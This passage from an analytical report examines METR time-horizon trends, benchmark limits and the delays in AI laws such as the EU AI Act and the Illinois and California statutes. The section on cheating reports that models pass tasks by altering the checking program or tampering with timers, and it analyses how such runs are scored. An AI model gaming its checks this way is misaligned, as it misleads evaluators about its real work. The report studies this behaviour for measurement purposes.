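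AI-assisted research could in principle speed up any field, since an agent that writes code can also build a visual test or try out a new image encoder. The benefit to vision depends on what developers choose to work on. Claude models scored lower than predicted on the multimodal GeoBench but higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic has focused more on code and Google more on multimodal tasks.

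If so, the best-documented acceleration comes from a company whose models may be a poor guide to visual progress. METR also lists the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers as one reason it may have overestimated the speed-up. Anthropic's rate of progress on the index could double while its models improved no faster than before at reading crowded diagrams.

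## How much do growth estimates depend on the way they are made?

Changing only the starting date cuts METR's doubling time for software tasks from 196 days to 89. Other choices, such as which people to time and how to score cheating, can change a single model's time horizon several-fold, but most have less effect on the growth rate. An error that doubles every model's horizon moves the whole trend line up without making it steeper. The growth rate is wrong only if the error differs between older and newer models. Most of the measurements come from software and research tasks, but multimodal tests have nearly all the same problems, and the problems are usually worse.

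### The starting date

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks with new estimates for 14 models. The table gives METR's doubling times for three starting dates. The last two columns use those doubling times to extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. A working month is about 167 hours.

| Models released since | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working month |
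|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 | 7-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 | 17-fold | February 2027 |

A government that wanted rules in place before AI could do a month of software work would have had 15 to 32 months from November 2025, depending on the growth estimate. For the trend starting in 2023, METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, but this interval reflects only the particular tasks and runs, not the choice of starting date.

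If growth sped up in 2024, as the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests, a trend measured from 2019 combines the old rate with the new one and is too slow for forecasting. A trend measured from 2024 relies on fewer models, so one unusual result affects it more. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, estimated recent growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) makes up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

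Growth estimates also depend on which models are included. METR doesn't measure every leading model, and its list of time horizons still had no entry for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 after an update in May 2026. Developers also have models that the public can't use. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the best score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's own figures, which start in late 2024. The Russian technology site ixbt reported this in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the time horizon doubles with every five index points, those rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months.

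The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule that out.

### The tasks and the people

Time Horizon 1.1 also shows how the choice of tasks affects the growth rate. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The horizon of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed.

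These two models came out 21 months apart. On the old tasks, the later model's horizon was 16 times as long as the earlier model's, or one doubling every 5.2 months. On the new tasks it was 59 times as long, or one every 3.6 months. Across all models since 2023, switching to the new tasks reduced the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set better, but thinks its mix of difficulty probably differs slightly from that of the old set.

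The human times are another weak point. The new set has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people successfully on only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. According to METR, they are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

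In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis with uncertain human times to test how much such problems matter. AI wrote nearly all of the code, which is public. Horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account, because a person giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. An error as large as the typical difference between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, since these errors affected older and newer models about equally.

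ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If those people worked twice as fast as the people on the short tasks, the long tasks would look half as long as they should, and METR would understate the newest horizons by a factor of two. If METR had recorded eight doublings in two years, the true number would then be nine, and the doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of 3.0. If METR had instead guessed twice the true length for its long tasks, the true number would be seven, and the doubling time would be 3.4 months. On these numbers, biased human times can distort the growth rate, but much less than the starting date does.

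### The fitted curve

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fit's regularisation, a penalty that keeps the curve from following noise too closely. Too strong a penalty can make the curve too flat. If a model passes most of the tasks it attempts, a curve that is too flat falls to 50% only at very long tasks, which makes the estimated horizon too long. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

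A 20% cut in a model's horizon is about a third of a doubling. At one doubling every four months, models would reach a given horizon five or six weeks later. The cut hardly affects the growth rate. If it applied only to the newest model in a two-year series, an 89-day doubling time would become 92 days.

The choice of success rate can make a bigger difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR originally estimated the model could handle tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, a record, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so it showed hardly any progress.

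Part of this comes from the formula, which describes each model with only two numbers, a horizon and a slope. Better results on very long tasks therefore make the whole curve flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on short tasks. METR finds similar growth at 50% and 80% across many models, but the difference between two successive models can be misleading.

### Too few long tasks

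To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026, few were left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated". For Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, METR estimated a length of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

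Claude Mythos Preview was even harder to measure. METR estimated its horizon to be at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee wrote in April that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. His doubt applies to the last few points on METR's chart, but less to the faster growth since 2024, which also appears in the Epoch index, based on data from many other tests.

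Benchmarks with longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months, it could pass 32 hours four months after reaching 16.

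### Cheating and the software around the model

A model can pass a task by cheating, for example by altering the program that checks its answer. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and human reviewers decide how to score the runs it flags. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if every cheating run counted as a failure and more than 270 hours if every one counted as a success. Another way of counting them gave 71 hours.

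An employer who asks for faster code gets nothing useful from a model that tampers with the timer, so the lowest figure is probably the best guide to useful work. But it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. If newer models cheat more, counting cheating as success makes growth look too fast, and counting it as failure may make growth look too slow.

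The harness is the software that runs a model during a test and sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute, it tested five models on the old tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while o3's was 94 with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. Much of the difference was probably noise. Only o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with one system than the other, and the three models METR also compared on the new tasks each had nearly the same horizon with both.

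The harness had a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test. The same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. ARC Prize uses the standard result to compare models from different companies. Someone who compared an older model's standard score with Astra's 99.9% would wrongly credit the newer model with much of the improvement that came from the harness.

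People see ARC-AGI tasks as coloured grids, but the tests store each grid as an array in which each number stands for a colour. A harness can give a model these numbers as text or turn them into an image. A model can therefore do well without interpreting an image, so ARC-AGI scores are weak evidence about vision.

The next table converts the differences in time horizons into months of progress, at one doubling every four months.

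| Source of the difference | Example | Size in doublings | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of the fitted curve | Up to 20% off recent horizons | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 122 or 164 minutes | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Systematic error in human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | 1.2 either way | 5 either way |
| Too few long tasks | Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 11 |
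| Too few long tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 15 |
| Scoring of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 to over 270 hours | Over 4.6 | Over 18 |

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version of the time horizon chart, which addressed the shortage of hard tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new tasks take people far longer than those in the original set, and some are more open-ended. The horizon still grows exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months.

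The new doubling time is about 110 days, which falls between January's figures for the 2023 and 2024 starting dates. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 therefore hadn't appeared on METR's tasks by then. The new doubling time also suggests that the fast growth since 2023 wasn't just a product of the old task set. But METR had to estimate how long people would need for at least some of the longest tasks, so the problem with human completion times remains.

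Models did much worse when success depended on judgement. In one task they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tasks in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

Neither result gives a growth rate. The score stays at zero as long as no design is useful, even if the designs are steadily improving. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones.

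### What happens in real work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that probably favour AI. Witkin notes that METR itself lists several. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few tasks limit resources, and few penalise a single mistake. In other work, METR found that AI's success rate drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

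In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work is large and growing. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI agents. He finds that, at 80% success, models could handle research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates that convert Epoch index scores into METR horizons are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure.

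Naam acknowledges that the gaps may be partly due to METR's times coming from people who are new to a task, since an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold adjustment would reduce the gaps to factors of about 4 and 3. At four months per doubling, that would cut them from about 20 months of progress to seven or eight.

His claim about growth matters more for forecasts. He says the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check over a slightly longer period. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

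The following calculation applies METR's formula to these percentages, assuming that all tasks in the first group take 2.8 hours and all those in the second take 5.7 hours. Because these times are one doubling apart, the slope b is the difference between the two logits. For March, the logits are −1.21 and −1.90, so b is 0.69.

| Month | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Slope b | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
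|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 0.69 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 0.46 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, a doubling time of about a year and a half. The 50% horizon more than doubled over the same period, doubling every five months. If the slope had stayed at METR's usual 0.6, the same percentages would imply a doubling every three to four months. Naam is right that these agents handle much shorter tasks at work than on METR's tests, but at 50% success the two growth rates are fairly close.

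The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the data. Success was well below 80% in both groups, so calculating them means extending the curve to much shorter tasks. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time about seven and a half months.

Changes in how staff use the agents could hide some of the progress. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they began to delegate harder work of the same estimated length, the success rate would rise more slowly than ability. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for systems that run finished models, so a shift from the first kind of work to the second would lower the average even if ability stayed the same.

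Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart as a reason not to infer very short timelines from METR's and Epoch AI's trends. This is a fair warning about levels. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the 80% horizon or something stricter, and can't rely on METR's headline figure. But someone using an agent to find a weakness in a computer system may be able to try many times and keep the one attempt that works, so for that risk a success rate of 50% or even 10% is enough.

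### Tests that are easy to score, and tests that are too easy

Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that a computer can check, because other tasks cost more to score. Developers can use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so models improve fastest on the work that is easiest to measure. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

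Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all office work is easy to check and that horizons on it double every four months, while horizons on the other half double every year. After two years, horizons would be 64 times as long on the easily checked work and only four times as long on the rest. A benchmark of only easily checked tasks would show just the 64-fold growth, however carefully its designers had timed people and scored the answers.

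The way designers choose questions can add to this. They often discard questions that current models answer correctly, and a model may have missed some of the remaining ones only by bad luck. That model would score higher on a second attempt without having improved, and the first new models to take the test would get some of the same gain.

Saturation has the opposite effect. If four models released four months apart had horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, but the longest tasks couldn't distinguish horizons above 16 hours, the chart would show 8, 16, 16 and 16. The horizon would have doubled three times in a year but appear to have doubled only once. The two biases could cancel out in a particular test, but there is no reason to expect that. Designers can remove the downward bias by adding harder tasks, as METR did in November. The upward bias is harder to fix, because someone has to judge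 the answers that a computer can't.

### Why multimodal estimates are less certain

Data on how long people take is scarcer for multimodal tests than for software tasks. MMMU-Pro and BabyVision report only people's accuracy, which isn't enough to calculate a time horizon, and the human completion times for OSWorld 2.0 are estimates. The doubling time for the original OSWorld also depends heavily on an assumed slope.

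The records of visual scores are short and inconsistent. OSWorld's scores don't go back far enough to compare growth since 2019 with growth since 2024, and both OSWorld and its successor have changed since release. METR could re-run 14 models when it changed its tasks, but many visual scores come from developers who tested their own models under different conditions.

On a visual test, the harness sets the image resolution and the number of video frames as well as the tools and memory, and it may add subtitles. Sharper screenshots and access to Python have both raised visual scores considerably. Models may also gain points by using clues in the text, as the scores without images showed.

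What should count as success is also less clear. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 won a video game by writing a program to play it. Such a run should count as a success in a test of computer use but probably as a failure in a test of following moving images.

There also appears to be no shared index of visual ability, and the Epoch index is too general to serve as one. An index built only from image, video and screen tests would make it harder to pick the benchmark with the fastest or slowest growth. That choice matters a great deal because image tests can differ widely, as MathVision and MMMU-Pro did in early 2026.

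Such an index would still need a meaningful scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current measure of AI has equal units, the way each degree on a thermometer marks the same rise in temperature. Benchmarks can usually show which model is better, he says, but not how much better. A visual index could show whether models were still improving and whether scores on one group of tests were falling behind. To call that improvement exponential, researchers would have to tie the scores to something people can count, such as hours of work or errors someone has to correct.

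## How long do AI laws take, and how far do models advance meanwhile?

AI laws take from three months to more than seven years to take effect, depending on the law and on whether one counts from signature or from the first proposal. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, while the last main duties of the EU's AI Act will apply more than seven years after the first proposal. Illinois's SB 315 leaves roughly 18 months between signature and the first audit year, during which models' time horizons on software tasks would double about five times at METR's latest rate. A law that takes years can still arrive in time, though, because many harms have little to do with how well models score on tests.

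### The pacing problem

Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between a technology and the law that governs it. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026) traces the problem to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980 and to work by Marchant and colleagues in 2011.

Collingridge's dilemma is that a new technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time the effects are clear, people and companies depend on it and it is much harder to change. A health ministry could set rules today for AI systems that read X-rays without a doctor, but it would have to guess which errors will matter. In ten years it might know, but by then hospitals might have too few radiologists to go back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a recent version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", which Xavier (2026) discusses in *Governing frontier general-purpose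 AI in the public sector*. A government that acts early may lock in a weak measure, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

The 2011 work also argued that the gap is growing, because technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Larry Downes gave a popular version of the claim in a 2009 book, quoted in The Bridge (2018), writing that technology changes "exponentially" and legal systems only "incrementally". Amin and colleagues start from the same contrast, with AI on a rising curve and oversight on a straight line. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, similarly told Euronews (2026) that "legislative processes are much slower than innovation".

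The evidence for exponential growth is good for time horizons on software tasks and much weaker for visual ability. It is less clear what it would mean for institutions to change linearly, since law has no score that rises from year to year. Researchers can instead measure the response time, from when a capability appears to when a rule for it takes effect.

Laws can fall further behind AI models even if lawmakers always respond at the same speed. Suppose every law takes a year and models' time horizons double every six months. A law prompted by one-hour tasks takes effect when models can do four-hour tasks. A second law, prompted by 16-hour tasks two years after the first was prompted, takes effect when models can do 64-hour tasks. The gap has grown from 3 hours to 48, though each law is two doublings late. The delay grows beyond two doublings only if lawmakers become slower or the doubling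 time shrinks.

Lawyers in the United States have argued for decades over whether rule-making has become slower. Many believe that federal agencies must follow so many procedures that they avoid making or updating rules, which is called ossification. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* tested this belief with data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, and its results "largely disconfirm" it. The agencies issued many rules, and fairly quickly. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined 1950 to 1990 and also found little sign of a serious or widespread problem. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected to their method, data and choice of period. In a 2025 survey of 1,460 leaders of state agencies, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee found that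 those agencies also issue many rules.

Counting the rules that agencies issue can't settle the dispute, because an agency could issue hundreds of routine rules a year and still need a decade for a contested one. A rule on advanced AI would probably be contested. But these studies give little support to the idea that institutions in general are slowing down, so a widening gap between AI and governance would have to come mainly from the speed of AI progress.

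### From proposal to effect

The table gives response times for four AI laws. The three American laws set safety duties for developers of the most advanced models. The dates for the EU AI Act after its proposal come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Law | Counted from | Counted to | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 39 |
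| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Power to enforce those duties, August 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, August 2028 | 87 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Vote in the legislature, June 2025 | Effect, January 2027 | 19 |
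| New York, RAISE Act | Signature, December 2025 | Effect, January 2027 | 12 |
| California, SB 53 | Signature, September 2025 | Effect, January 2026 | 3 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signature | First audit year | about 18 |

Passing a law is only part of the delay. The EU took 39 months to turn its proposal into law, then allowed another 40 before the first duties for high-risk AI. These duties cover AI used for purposes such as hiring, education and border control, and were originally due in August 2026. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices were to follow by August 2027, when an earlier version of the European Commission's timeline ended.

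The EU postponed both sets of duties in an amending law called the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that companies needed more time because many of the technical standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were unfinished. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. The process took about eight months, a fifth of the time the AI Act took.

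The American figures look short partly because most of them count from the date the law was signed. California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months to get a law on advanced AI into effect.

Counting from the proposal overstates how far models outran the rules, because lawmakers can update a text while they negotiate. The AI Act proposed in 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Negotiators added one after ChatGPT appeared and settled the main points in December 2023. So the fairest period to measure is the 20 months from that agreement to August 2025, when the duties for those models began.

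METR's results cover almost exactly this period. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a software time horizon 59 times as long as that of the GPT-4 version from November 2023. Visual reasoning also improved considerably. On Vals AI's version of MMMU-Pro, a visual reasoning benchmark, the lowest error rate fell by about three quarters between August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties.

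The Commission used its new powers quickly. By 26 August 2026, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). This was its first regulatory move under the Act, more than five years after the law was proposed.

### How far models advance in the meantime

To convert a waiting period into doublings, divide it by the doubling time. The growth over that period is then

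growth = 2^(T/d)

where T is the wait and d the doubling time, both in months. The table uses METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and its original one of seven.

| Wait | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth | Doublings at 7 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, signature to effect | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8-fold | 0.4 | 1.3-fold |
| RAISE Act, signature to effect | 12 | 3.3 | 10-fold | 1.7 | 3.3-fold |
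| Postponement of the EU's stand-alone high-risk duties | 16 | 4.4 | 22-fold | 2.3 | 4.9-fold |
| SB 315, signature to first audit year | 18 | 5.0 | 32-fold | 2.6 | 5.9-fold |

If the best model could handle 16-hour tasks when Illinois's governor signed SB 315, then at the slower rate the best model in the first audit year would handle tasks of about 95 hours, or nearly two and a half working weeks. At the faster rate, it would handle tasks of 512 hours, or about three working months. In either case, an auditor who prepared for the models available at signing would face very different ones.

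These rates are for software tasks, and image and screen tests would give different ones. If the horizon for computer use doubles every three to six months, as the OSWorld scores suggest, it would double three to six times in 18 months. The error rate on MMMU-Pro has halved roughly once a year, so it would halve about one and a half times over the same period. A regulator concerned with misread documents would therefore have a smaller change to plan for than one concerned with agents that write software.

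If the trend in computer use holds, some model will complete half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 during 2027. The EU's first duties for high-risk AI, including AI used in hiring, begin on 2 December 2027. Employers could have agents that work through a file of job applications on screen before those duties apply.

### The ban on AI-generated intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers video and audio. Companies may still sell a system that could produce such material if it has adequate safeguards, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on its final vote. The ban covers generating images rather than reasoning about them, but its dates are clear enough to measure how long the EU took to respond.

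Sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, prompted it. On 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, users of his social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photos. Over nine days Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates reported by The Decoder. X restricted the feature on 8 January.

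The law followed in several steps:

- On 26 January, 26 days after the flood began, the Commission opened an investigation under an older law, the Digital Services Act, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).
- On 7 May, after about four months, Parliament and the member states agreed on the Omnibus with the ban in it. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) welcomed the deal.
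- On 27 July, after about seven months, the Omnibus entered into force.
- On 2 December, after 11 months, the ban began to apply.

Eleven months is fast for a law that binds 27 countries. It was possible largely because the Commission had proposed the Omnibus six weeks before the flood, so Members of Parliament could attach the ban to an existing bill. The EU also had to finish that bill before August to postpone the high-risk duties in time. An older EU plan to criminalize creating and sharing such deepfakes lacked these advantages, and Tweakers' *EU komt met wet die maken en verspreiden van deepfakeporno expliciet verbiedt* reported that it was expected to take effect only in 2027.

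The response time also depends on which event it is measured from. The 11-month figure measures how fast the EU reacted to a scandal. Global News reports that xAI launched Grok's image tool in the summer of 2025, about a year and a half before the response. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the spread of "nudification" tools to 2017, which makes the response time nine years. Someone targeted by classmates with one of the older apps in 2019 would have waited seven years for the same protection.

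Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible on 2 December, the day the ban took effect, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission sent questions about such apps to Google, Apple and Meta the same day, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Its guidelines on how to apply the ban were still a draft, open for comments until January 2027.

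### How soon open-weight models catch up

Most legal duties for advanced AI fall on the company that controls a model. That company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, close the accounts of people who misuse it, or withdraw it. It loses most of this control if it releases the model's weights, because people can then run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing. So lawmakers who worry about what a closed model can do have a second deadline, which is when an open-weight model can do the same.

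Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models match the best closed ones after about four months. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months for tasks in hacking and cyber defence. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles between one and two times in four to seven months.

Suppose a closed model had gained a dangerous ability on the day Illinois's governor signed SB 315. If downloadable models lag closed ones by four to seven months, people could download a model with that ability 11 to 14 months before the first audit year begins. Only California's three-month wait in the first table is shorter than the lag, and it excludes the time the legislature spent on the bill.

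The lag is an average over many tests, and a particular ability may take more or less time to spread. Large models need expensive hardware, so some people can't run them even when the parameters are free. The company with the best open-weight model could decide not to publish the next one.

There appears to be no such estimate for visual reasoning, but one result suggests the lag there isn't much longer. In Moonshot AI's July 2026 comparison on BabyVision, its open-weight Kimi K3 came within five points of the best closed model when both could use Python.

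### When a slow law is still in time

For many harms, a law doesn't go out of date as models improve, although all these conversions into doublings assume that it does. Tools for undressing people in photos had existed for years when the Grok scandal began. The difference was that a large social network now offered one to its users, on the same site where the victims had posted their pictures. Benchmark scores would not have predicted this, and a ban written in 2019 would have covered the case as well as one written in 2026.

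Older laws can also apply to new technology. DW notes that Grok's undressing function did not exist when the Digital Services Act entered into force in 2022. The Commission could still use the Act within a month, because it refers to broad "systemic risks" rather than particular technologies. But X had restricted the feature before the investigation opened, and the Act didn't ban undressing tools. Lagodinsky, one of the politicians behind the new ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked sufficient tools, and perhaps determination.

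*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes much further and argues that lawmakers should rarely write special laws for new technology. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and courts can apply existing rules on injury, contracts and crime case by case. Dickinson also warns that hasty laws tend to protect large companies from small ones. When Mississippi required social networks to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

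This works best when a court can put the harm right afterwards. A company that loses money to a fake invoice can sue the person who sent it, and the judge doesn't need to know which model drew the logo. But courts are also slow. In 2001, a US appeals court, ruling on what Microsoft had done six years earlier, remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, compensation six years later would not help the patients.

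A law can become outdated even if its wording is general. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive, old or new, found to cause cancer in animals. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could do this at very high doses, so the ban covered many substances with trivial risks. Congress didn't change it until 1996.

The EU's high-risk duties depend on what people use a system for, so they should stay useful longer than rules based on test scores. A program that rates applicants from video interviews can discriminate against some of them whether it scores 60% or 90% on MMMU-Pro. The harm from the 16-month postponement is better measured by the number of applicants such programs judge in the meantime than by the number of doublings.

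Doublings matter most for harms that begin only when models reach a certain level of ability. For example, breaking into a bank's network without help might require a model with a time horizon of several days. A few months after the first model reaches that level, an open-weight model may reach it too. A rule meant to prevent those attacks has to take effect before models can carry them out, whereas a rule on hiring can still help future applicants after a delay of years.

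## Which rules can adapt without a new law?

The EU can change several of its AI rules without passing a new law, but by late November 2026 it had apparently not used any of its formal powers to do so. The European Commission can move the threshold that triggers the strictest duties, or place a single model under those duties whatever its size. California relies more on yearly reviews, and its legislature must still vote on any change to the law's definitions. Most of these rules cover AI in general, though the EU's criteria for singling out a model include whether it works with images.

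| Mechanism | Who can start it | How long it takes | Used by late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EU compute threshold | The Commission | Drafting, then three to six months in which Parliament or the member states can veto it | Apparently not |
| EU designation of a single model | The Commission | No deadline | Apparently not |
| Formal alert from the EU's scientific panel | A majority of its 60 members | No deadline | Apparently not |
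| Revision of the EU code of practice | The AI Office, with companies and outside experts | No fixed timetable | Apparently not |
| Review of California's definitions | The Department of Technology, which advises the legislature | Yearly | First one due by 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit in Illinois | An outside auditor | Yearly | Not yet due |

### The compute threshold

Regulators use the number of additions and multiplications used to train a model as a rough guide to what it will be able to do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. The Act then classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Under the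 European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule adopted under a power in an existing law. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons on software tasks would double once or twice during that period alone. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force.

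Better training methods weaken a fixed threshold, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability. If the amount falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years

computation needed = C₀ ÷ g^t

where C₀ is the original amount. Estimates of g for general-purpose models run from about 3 to 6. A capability that took 10^25 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years at the slower rate (10^25 ÷ 9) and about 2.8 × 10^23 at the faster one (10^25 ÷ 36). No comparable estimate for visual ability appears to exist.

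*GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine, cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The model came out in July 2024, and at the rates above, a developer could have trained an equally capable model below the threshold nine to 15 months later.

It is debatable whether the newer model should face the strictest duties. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Llama 3 405B is now far behind those models. Training runs have also grown, so a model can pass 10^25 operations without being near the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But if a model from 2024 could help someone attack a power grid, a cheap equivalent could do the same in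 2026, and more people could afford to make one. To cover that model, the Commission would have to lower the threshold.

The European Commission has said that it could adjust the existing threshold in the EU AI Act and introduce others. The Act also lets it add benchmarks.

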